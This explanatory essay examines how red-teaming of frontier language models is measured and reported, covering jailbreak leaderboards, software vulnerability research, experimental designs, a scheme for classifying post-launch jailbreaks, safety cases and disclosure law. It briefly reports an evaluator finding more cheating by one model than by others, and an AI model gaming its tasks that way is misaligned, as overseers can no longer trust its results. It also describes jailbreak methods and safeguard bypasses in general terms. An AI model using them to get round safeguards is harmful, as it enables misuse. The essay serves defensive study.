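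The test counted a jailbreak as successful only if three automated judges agreed. Compared with human labels, this method missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. In biology it missed about a third of successes. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on every biology request would register on only about two-thirds of them, short of the three-quarters needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been that even, because the test did find universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. But the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and the zeros are somewhat less certain than they look.

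None of this is likely to explain the difference between 448 and zero. The safeguards do differ in effectiveness, at least against prepared attacks. Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

Documentation is a much less certain explanation for the difference. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its layered safeguards that July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the same two companies were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Reports from outsiders may have helped them improve, or companies that take jailbreaks seriously may build both good classifiers and good reporting channels. Four companies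 are too few for any statistical method to separate these explanations. FAR.AI also measured how many attacks worked in a test and didn't count the jailbreaks that happened in use.

Comparing two models from one company removes some of the differences between developers. Expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found about as many or more in Grok 4.5, and random search found more in Grok 4.5 overall. SpaceXAI may have fixed the biology findings and neglected the rest, or it may have added a biology filter without consulting any findings, and the leaderboard result would be the same either way.

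### Why another test found hundreds of jailbreaks in Fable 5

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, but a June 2026 study, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, seems to contradict the Fable 5 result. It used automated attacks on Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. A later revision added Fable 5.1 and a panel of five judge models, and required at least four of them to classify an answer as harmful. It counts 620 successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 and 1,315 of Opus 4.8.

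Only two kinds of attack ran in full against all three models. One was an adaptive search, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompts based on the target's answers. The other was a one-shot rewording, in which the attacking model has one try and gets no feedback.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, one-shot rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
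| Success rate, both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The two studies mostly measured different things. FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on most of the requests in a domain. In Franco's study, each success was on a single request, and the adaptive search generated new prompts for every request, so even hundreds of successes don't amount to one reusable technique. FAR.AI also tested only weapons and hacking, whereas Franco's ten categories include harassment, misinformation and bad financial advice, which developers guard against less heavily.

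The studies agree fairly well where they overlap. Franco also tried fixed disguises that don't adapt to the target, which are the closest match to FAR.AI's prepared attacks. They worked 17 times in 46,956 attempts on Fable 5, or 0.04%. On cybersecurity requests, the two attacks in the table succeeded against Fable 5 0.28% of the time. Their success rate against Opus 4.8 was much higher, at 9.24%, but still far below what a universal jailbreak would need.

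Franco didn't model the full safeguards of a finished product, such as output filters and account monitoring, and expects these to lower the success rate in practice. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that got an answer, adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage against that attack came from answering less often. Fable 5 kept its advantage against one-shot rewording even when unanswered attempts were excluded.

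Fable 5.1 was the easiest model to jailbreak by the study's main measure, though it should have been the hardest if each release simply built on the findings from the last one. Opus 4.8 does worse if one or two judges are enough to confirm a success. Franco also used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the exact size of the decline in resistance is uncertain.

The child safety results make it easy to give documentation too much credit. Franco's first round had identified child safety as the most serious weakness, and adaptive search then succeeded on 5.5% of these requests with Fable 5.1, compared with 10.2% with Fable 5. Franco takes this drop as evidence that targeted repairs work. But successes from one-shot rewording rose from one to 34, so the total for the two attacks barely changed, from 77 to 75. Someone who reran only the adaptive search would have concluded that the weakness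 was nearly half fixed, when it was about as easy to exploit as before. The study also doesn't establish whether Anthropic used the June findings or made a targeted repair.

### Faults found before and after a software release

Software engineers have much longer records of faults found before and after release. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, studied two releases of a large commercial system and found that modules with many faults before release tended to have few afterwards. By analogy, a red team's long list of findings on one subject would be a sign that the subject is now fairly safe.

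The result has not replicated well. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the analysis on five consecutive releases of a large telecommunications system, and an earlier replication used three telecommunications projects. A summary of work on Fenton and Ohlsson's hypotheses reports that the same modules tended to be fault-prone before and after release in both replications.

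Testing can remove most of the faults and still produce either pattern, so neither pattern shows whether testing helped. Suppose two modules each contain 20 faults, and the testers spend most of their time on one of them. They find 18 of its faults and only five of the other's, which leaves two and 15 for users to discover. The module with more faults found before release has fewer left after it, as in the original study. Now suppose one module contains 100 faults and the other ten, and the testers find 80% of each. They find 80 and eight, which leaves 20 and two. The module with more faults found before release also has more left after it, as in the replications.

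The replications are the safer guide for red-teaming. If testers found many jailbreaks for one kind of request, it is reasonable to expect more for that kind after launch, even if the developer fixed every finding. The UK institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards fit that expectation, although all of them came before launch.

### Whether finding holes uses them up

If a program has a limited number of security holes, finding and fixing them should make the next one harder to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented at a workshop in 2004, Rescorla doubted that this was happening. His data were consistent with people finding holes in a given program at a constant rate for years. He saw no convincing decline in that rate for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0, and the decline he saw for Red Hat 6.2 could have had other causes.

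Rescorla also worked out when a researcher who finds a hole should disclose it. He assumed that the fix and the description come out together. Some people install the fix late, and attackers who read the description break into their computers, at a total cost of C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, there is a probability p that an attacker finds the same hole. The attacker then exploits it privately, at a cost of C_priv, until it becomes public and causes the cost C_pub as well. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

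p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If C_pub is 10 and C_priv is 5, for example, disclosure reduces harm only if the chance of rediscovery is above two-thirds. If there are so many holes that people rarely find the same one, the chance will be much lower, and the researcher would do less harm by staying silent. Rescorla assumed that every rediscovery would be by an attacker. That assumption favours disclosure, so his doubts didn't depend on being pessimistic about who rediscovers a hole.

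The calculation changes for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can update it for everyone at once and no customers install the fix late. If C_pub fell from 10 to 1 in the example, disclosure would be worthwhile with a rediscovery chance above 17%. The developer can also fix the weakness and publish nothing, which Rescorla's formula doesn't cover. For hosted models, then, the formula is a reason to report a jailbreak to the developer, but not to tell the public afterwards. Rescorla found no good data showing that the embarrassment of publication pushes makers of ordinary software to improve, as some people hope, and found some anecdotes against it.

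Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested whether finding security holes leaves fewer to find. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritised security, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. To avoid mixing old and new code, they concentrated on 87 vulnerabilities already present in the first version. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

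The decline was slow. Half of the reported old vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be found, and a statistical model suggested that about a third of all the old vulnerabilities were still undiscovered at the end. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were searching. If people had halved the time they spent looking for old vulnerabilities, reports could have dropped from 58 to about 29 even if the remaining vulnerabilities had become no harder to find.

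In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and fewer for two Apache products. For Mozilla and one of the Apache products, the number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes may therefore mean that there were fewer vulnerabilities, or that fewer people were working on them.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, supports the optimistic reading. It covers 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD over 22 years and 1,630 in the Firefox browser over nine. In both programs, known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell from version to version. Newly written code showed no such trend, so the improvement seems to have come more from repairing old code than from writing better code. Some of the decline in the latest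 versions may be illusory, because people haven't yet had time to find their vulnerabilities.

Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD. Shi and colleagues warn that attackers and researchers may have looked harder at Firefox because more people use it. Comparing jailbreak counts for a chatbot with 100 million users and one with a million raises the same problem.

XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no significant overall rise or fall in security bugs across many projects, although some had strong upward or downward trends. On balance, the software evidence suggests that sustained repair can make a program safer, but that it takes years and doesn't work in every program.

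### Where the software comparison breaks down

OpenBSD had time to improve because most of its code stayed the same. At the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, 61% was unchanged from the first version they examined. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within six months. If finding half of a language model's weaknesses took 2.6 years, its developer would replace it several times in that period. Some work carries over, since developers reuse attack collections, classifier training data and earlier jailbreaks as tests. But a newly trained model can respond differently to attacks that its predecessor resisted, as Fable 5.1 apparently did.

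A security hole is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, and correcting them removes it. A jailbreak exploits behaviour the model learned from an enormous number of examples, so engineers can't trace it to a faulty line. That makes it harder to count a model's weaknesses, or even to tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same one.

New software may also have a quiet period before people know it well enough to break it. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied this "honeymoon effect" in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* by measuring the time from a version's release to the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability. Developers can hardly count on such a period for a chatbot, because attackers bring techniques from other models and need only ordinary language to try them.

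These differences mostly make it harder to exhaust the weaknesses in a language model than in an operating system. The main exception is that language models can be fixed faster. The decline in OpenBSD vulnerabilities is therefore a poor guide to how quickly repair would work for chatbots.

### Studies that could answer the question

The cleanest experiment would use two copies of a model, identical except that only one contains the fixes prompted by the red team. The developer would randomly assign new testers to a copy, without telling them which one they had, and compare how long each group took to find a jailbreak. Neither copy would be released, so the public would not be at risk.

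To resemble real use, the test also needs to include patches. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how to do this for a developer that patches its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester with a working jailbreak could complete a whole list of prohibited requests before the next patch, while a real attacker might only be able to use a few answers a day. The developer would therefore also patch the system as soon as a tester had completed as many requests as a real attacker could use in a day. It could then give altered versions of the jailbreak to other testers to check whether the patch blocks those too.

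Testers' hours are hard to measure. For the Constitutional Classifiers bounty, Sharma and colleagues divided time into short blocks and counted a tester as active in any block with at least one query. They chose the block length that made the total best match the hours testers reported in a survey. Testers may overestimate their hours, but in a randomised comparison this would matter little if both groups did so equally.

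The sealed experiment would measure how fixes affect effort. To learn how they affect real incidents, a developer could fix a random half of its findings at launch and the other half a month later, then count how often outsiders exploited the findings in each half. But the developer would be knowingly leaving weaknesses in a public product. That might be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces rude poems, but the answer matters most for jailbreaks that help with something like a biological weapon, and leaving those unfixed would be indefensible.

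The experiment would also need many incidents. If the fixes prevented a third of them, it would need roughly 118 incidents among the unfixed findings and 78 among the fixed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold, assuming incidents occur independently. Fable 5 had at least one confirmed bypass in its first three weeks, so a single launch might never produce enough incidents.

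A staged release would avoid leaving some users without a fix indefinitely. The developer could give the repaired version to randomly chosen groups of accounts in successive weeks and compare incidents between accounts that have it and accounts still waiting. Attackers could spoil the comparison by opening accounts in several groups and using whichever account had the weakest version. A staged release also can't isolate the effect of publication, because everyone can read a published finding on the same day.

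Another kind of staged release gives defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners first. Mozilla reportedly used it to fix 271 Firefox vulnerabilities before the public release. In the paper's simplified setting, about 168 days of exclusive access works best and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, or by about a fifth. This figure doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because the attacks exploit flaws in other people's software. It is also a calculated result that nobody has checked against real attacks.

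A developer could isolate the effect of publication by fixing every weakness its red team found and publishing a random half of them. Researchers would then check whether the published weaknesses disappeared from other companies' models faster than the unpublished ones, and whether attackers exploited them more often in the meantime. This raises an ethical problem because other companies' models may have the same weaknesses. Warning those companies privately beforehand would protect their users, but it would also reveal the unpublished half to them and weaken the comparison.

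FAR.AI may be in a good position to run a milder version. It sent developers an unredacted report before publication, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that it held some attacks back. Suppose the disclosed and undisclosed attacks each worked on 40% of requests this year, and next year the disclosed attacks worked on 10% and the undisclosed ones on 30%. The 10-point fall in the undisclosed attacks would be a rough measure of general improvement, and the further 20-point fall in the disclosed attacks would be the effect of disclosure. This would work only if FAR.AI had chosen the held-back attacks at random, or at least matched them to the others. It would also measure the effect of private disclosure to developers, not of publishing a system card.

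Researchers could study actual launches without withholding anything. Before each launch, they would register the hours of red-teaming, the number of findings, the share fixed and how much the developer planned to publish. They would also define an incident and set the length of the follow-up and the adjustments for users and capability, so that nobody could choose these after seeing the results. An outside team would run the same set of attacks on every model, including some adaptive ones.

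Comparing successive models from one company would control for differences that stay constant, such as a long-standing commitment to safety, but not for those that change with each release, including capability and attackers' interest. It would also yield few comparisons. OpenAI's three releases between April and September 2026 allow only two, and six companies releasing at that pace would provide 12 in half a year, too few to separate the effects of testing, fixing, publishing, capability and budget. Such a study would probably need several years of launches and developers willing to share their records even when the results were embarrassing.

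## How to read a baseline when a jailbreak appears later

When someone jailbreaks a released model, people usually ask whether the developer should have anticipated it. Nobody can yet answer that for releases in general, but the red-team record can help answer it for a single jailbreak.

The first step is to establish when the jailbreak happened, the exact model version, which safeguards were running, and what the attacker got. For example, OpenAI put its August versions of GPT-5.6 behind the same safeguards as the July ones, so the July card's description of the classifiers still applied, but its scores for the model alone may not have.

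### Six classes of later jailbreak

A reader can then work through these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the matter.

1. Did the testers find this same jailbreak? If they did and the developer didn't fix it, it was known and left open. If the developer did fix it, it was fixed but returned.
2. Does the jailbreak exploit the same weakness as a finding that the developer fixed? If so, it is a variant of a fixed finding.
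3. Did the tests cover this kind of harm, attack and configuration? If they did, the jailbreak was within scope but missed. If not, it was outside scope.

If the record is too thin to answer one of these questions, it is impossible to tell which class the jailbreak belongs to.

| Class | What it implies about the testing | About the fix | About the decision to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and left open | It found the weakness | There was none | It was sound only if the developer had judged the risk correctly |
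| Fixed but returned | It found the weakness, but perhaps nobody retested the released version | It failed, or it never reached this version | It relied on a repair that customers didn't have |
| Variant of a fixed finding | It found the weakness, but the retests were too narrow | It was too narrow | It was sound only if the developer had allowed for variants |
| Within scope but missed | The testers had too little time, the wrong skills or bad luck | Nothing | It may have relied too heavily on a clean test |
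| Outside scope | Nothing about how well the testers searched, but somebody chose to leave this area out | Nothing | It relied on other evidence about this area, or on none |
| Impossible to tell | The record is inadequate, though the testing may have been good | Nothing | Outsiders can't judge it |

Even a good red team can miss a jailbreak that someone finds after launch. Suppose experts need 1,000 hours on average to find a certain jailbreak, and the red team spends 100. The team will miss it about 90% of the time. If 10,000 equally skilled people then spend an hour each on the released model, about ten of them will find it. Each of the ten could truthfully say they broke the model within an hour, even though the red team did nothing wrong. Judging the testers therefore requires knowing roughly how much effort everyone put in after launch, including those who failed.

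If the developer knew about a weakness and left it open, the launch decision matters more than the testing. Launching can be reasonable if the jailbreak takes a lot of work and the answers it produces are of little use. A reader should look for the reason the developer wrote down when it decided to launch, because without one a considered decision looks the same as an oversight.

### Four launches

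The table applies the procedure to four models.

| Model | Later jailbreak | Most likely class | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Instructions for incendiary and explosive devices within a day of launch | Impossible to tell | Violent attack planning was in scope, but it isn't public whether testers tried simple recipes, or found this weakness and OpenAI left it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon's bypass of the cyber safeguards | Within scope but missed | It may have been known and left open, because one firm had found uneven blocking of borderline requests on another model with similar safeguards |
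| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged | Known and left open | The public knew about it, but DeepSeek may not have, or it may have tried a fix that failed |
| GPT-5.6 | A universal jailbreak that produced help with cyber attacks | Impossible to tell | It may be one that the UK institute found before launch, or a later variant |

The GPT-5.6 entry comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who mentioned the jailbreak in August 2026 without dating it. If somebody found it after launch, readers of the record had been warned, since the institute expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

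None of the four classifications is certain, though OpenAI could probably settle the two for its own models quickly by checking its internal records. A jailbreak's class also doesn't measure its severity. Anthropic and the US government disagreed mostly about how dangerous Amazon's bypass was, and knowing that the testers had missed it would not have resolved that disagreement.

### The risk of hindsight

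Suppose a system card contains the sentence "Testers found some weaknesses in long conversations, and we mitigated them." A month later, someone jailbreaks the model over six messages. The red team's admirers can say it predicted the jailbreak, critics can say the fix failed, and the developer can say the technique was new. The sentence is compatible with all three claims and would be compatible with almost any other jailbreak.

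Companies' safety policies have a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, so outsiders can't easily check afterwards whether a company did what its policy said.

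The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules, so the low scores are unsurprising. The researchers also scored the companies' written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. But outsiders can compare later events only with those promises.

The remedy is to fix the scope and predictions before launch. A useful prediction is one that could turn out wrong, such as how many hours expert teams will need to find a universal jailbreak. "We expect some jailbreaks to occur" is useless for this purpose because it could hardly be wrong.

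A simple way to test whether a record is too vague is to show people who haven't followed the news ten real jailbreaks of the model and ten invented ones, and ask them to pick out the real ones using only the record. If they do no better than chance, the record didn't predict those jailbreaks, even if it seems to fit them now.

Even with a fixed scope, a developer can make its testers look good by defining that scope narrowly, so that few later jailbreaks count as missed and many count as outside scope. The number of misses is therefore informative only alongside a list of what the developer left out of scope.

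Edits made after launch can also introduce hindsight into a baseline. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in revised policies without providing a change log or giving a reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, which should help readers separate what the company wrote at launch from what it added later.

### The minimum for a usable record

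Feffer and colleagues propose that every report on a red-team exercise state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, the mitigations that followed, and any other tests of the same system. They also want developers to name the significant risks they knowingly left untested.

This would be a good minimum for most readers, but it isn't enough for sorting later jailbreaks. A developer could meet all four requirements without mentioning a finding it had decided not to fix. If that weakness later led to a jailbreak, a reader would wrongly conclude that the testers had missed it.

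Sorting later jailbreaks requires a separate entry for each finding. Here is an invented example: "Finding 14 is a universal jailbreak for cyber attacks. It took six hours of expert work, with access to the classifiers' verdicts. It was fixed on 20 June, and the original and 30 variants failed on the release version." An entry for an unfixed finding would include the reason it was not fixed. The record also needs the exact version and safeguards tested, the areas covered and left out, and dated predictions.

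With these items, a reader can answer most of the questions in the procedure. Judging whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness remains difficult because it often requires the prompts, which the developer has good reason to withhold.

### What to publish and what to share in confidence

The entry for Finding 14 would help an attacker very little, because the weakness is closed and the entry doesn't describe the technique. An entry for an open weakness is riskier, because even without the technique, attackers would learn that a way in exists, roughly where it is, and how long an expert took to find it. A developer could publish only the number of open findings at launch, show the entries to outside evaluators, and publish the entries once it has fixed the weaknesses.

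Readers would then have to trust that nobody rewrote the entries in the meantime. To address this, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the full record on launch day. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. When the developer later releases the record, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches. A match proves that the record hasn't changed since launch, but not that the developer wrote it honestly or included everything.

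OpenAI already divides its information in a similar way. To prepare for more dangerous future models, it wrote four scenarios for novel biological threats. It showed them to selected outsiders but not the public, and used the outsiders' input to design six test tasks. It published that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from red-teamers attempting those tasks, so about one in 15 got through. Anyone can follow that figure over time, but only people who have seen the scenarios can judge whether the tasks were realistic.

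Evaluators give up some independence when they receive information in confidence. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published.

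In the approved summary, METR reported that it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. This shows that a developer with a veto may still allow unfavorable findings to be published. But the veto could make an evaluator more cautious about what it writes, and readers would be unable to tell. METR at least disclosed the arrangement at the top of its summary.

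Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest narrower confidentiality agreements for people who report jailbreaks. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness. This seems better than permanent secrecy, because a general description of a fixed weakness helps readers far more than attackers, unless the technique still works on another company's model.

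Governments are another audience for confidential records. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised designated US agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards. Officials with a confidential record could at least check whether a newly reported bypass resembles one they already know.

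### How a baseline enters a launch decision

To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer needs more than a list of findings; it needs an argument connecting them to the harm they might allow. In other industries, engineers call this a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable of causing serious harm. Once a model is capable of that, the argument has to rest on its safeguards.

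In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues work through such an argument for an imaginary developer. It begins by measuring how much effort red-teamers need to get harmful requests answered. Experts write a set of requests that represents the route to one kind of disaster, and each red-teamer tries to get as many answered as possible. A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests had been answered after a given number of hours.

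The developer leaves the testers' accounts open so that their search isn't interrupted. It tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would have lost. A separate team measures that time by trying to get round the identity checks on new accounts.

The developer then estimates how much misuse this effort would prevent. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

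where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has invested time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the model and for a model without safeguards. Safeguards shift the unprotected curve to the right, because an attacker needs the same answers as before but must also spend time on jailbreaking. The risk that the model adds is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model at all.

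Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt an attack and each gives up after three months. Without the model, 0.5% succeed. With an unprotected model, 1% succeed within one month, 1.5% within six weeks and 10% within three months. If safeguards delay each attacker by two months, an attacker gets as far in three months as they would in one month with an unprotected model. About one attempt a year then succeeds, compared with 0.5 without the model and ten with no safeguards.

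The developer must decide beforehand how much added risk it will accept. If its limit is one extra success a year, it can launch, because the safeguarded model adds only half a success a year. The developer can use the same numbers to set a trigger for acting later. If the delay falls from two months to six weeks, attackers will succeed 1.5% of the time, and the added risk will reach the limit.

The red team keeps working after launch to notice this in time. It looks for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as real attackers would. When the forecast approaches the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily and checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross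 the limit, because attackers still had a lot of work to do.

A safety case lets a developer interpret a later jailbreak more precisely than as a failure of the safeguards. If the jailbreak took about as much effort as the red team had measured, the estimate still holds and nothing needs to change. If it was much easier, the developer has to recalculate. A jailbreak outside the tested scope may call for a new argument, because the developer had claimed that the model could cause serious harm only by the tested route.

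The method's weak point is its inputs, because nobody knows how many people attempt such attacks or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can choose numbers that err on the side of caution, but if they are too cautious, the method would raise alarms so often that people would ignore them. The method also works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, since a month would be far too long to respond.

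Still, the calculation makes disagreements easier to locate. Critics who think the limit is too high or the number of attackers too low can change that figure and check whether the conclusion still holds. OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 is harder to examine this way because the company's Safety Advisory Group drew on the full internal report for its advice, and the public has only the summary.

Anthropic has also announced that it will start putting preliminary mitigations in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. But its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. A trigger based on how much effort a jailbreak takes would apply earlier, once that effort had fallen far enough to make such an attack likely.

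### What the law requires

European and Californian rules now require parts of this record. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks. Under the Code as published in July 2025, they must also send the office a report on each model before putting it on the market. In it, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which gives it a written trigger before launch if it states them precisely.

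After release, signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. For example, a company has two days if the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten if someone died.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is unclear. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the penalty may discourage companies from making the precise commitments that readers need.

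As enacted in 2025, SB 53 also requires a public report by the time a new model is released. In that report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outside evaluators' role in them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

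Both sets of rules define incidents mainly by harm or loss of control, so developers would usually not have to report a jailbreak that hurts nobody. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 probably wouldn't have counted as an incident. Neither set requires developers to publish a list of findings. The legal record will therefore help regulators more than outsiders who want to classify a jailbreak.

### The charge of "security theater"

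Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming can come close to "security theater", a display of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but object to presenting it as an answer to every worry about AI. A 2023 US executive order, for example, mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify what testers should look for or what should happen to their findings.

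The charge rests on what followed the tests. None of the six exercises stopped a launch, and when researchers reported jailbreaks to companies, the weaknesses mostly persisted. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT, but only after the researchers had published their paper, 90 days after they first told the company. If this is how developers respond, they can announce that they have red-teamed a model and treat the announcement as approval.

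Feffer and colleagues report that in all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Because it keeps finding real problems, red-teaming has some value even if the people in charge ignore the results.

Red-teaming is theatre only if no result could change what the developer does. A developer can rule this out in advance by stating which result would delay the launch and letting an outsider check whether it occurred. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, for example, the imaginary developer may not release a model whose estimated risk is above a set limit.

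The reply is more convincing about repairing safeguards than about deciding whether to launch. Red-team findings clearly changed GPT-5.6's safeguards before its launch, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 even though the UK institute couldn't verify its final safeguards.
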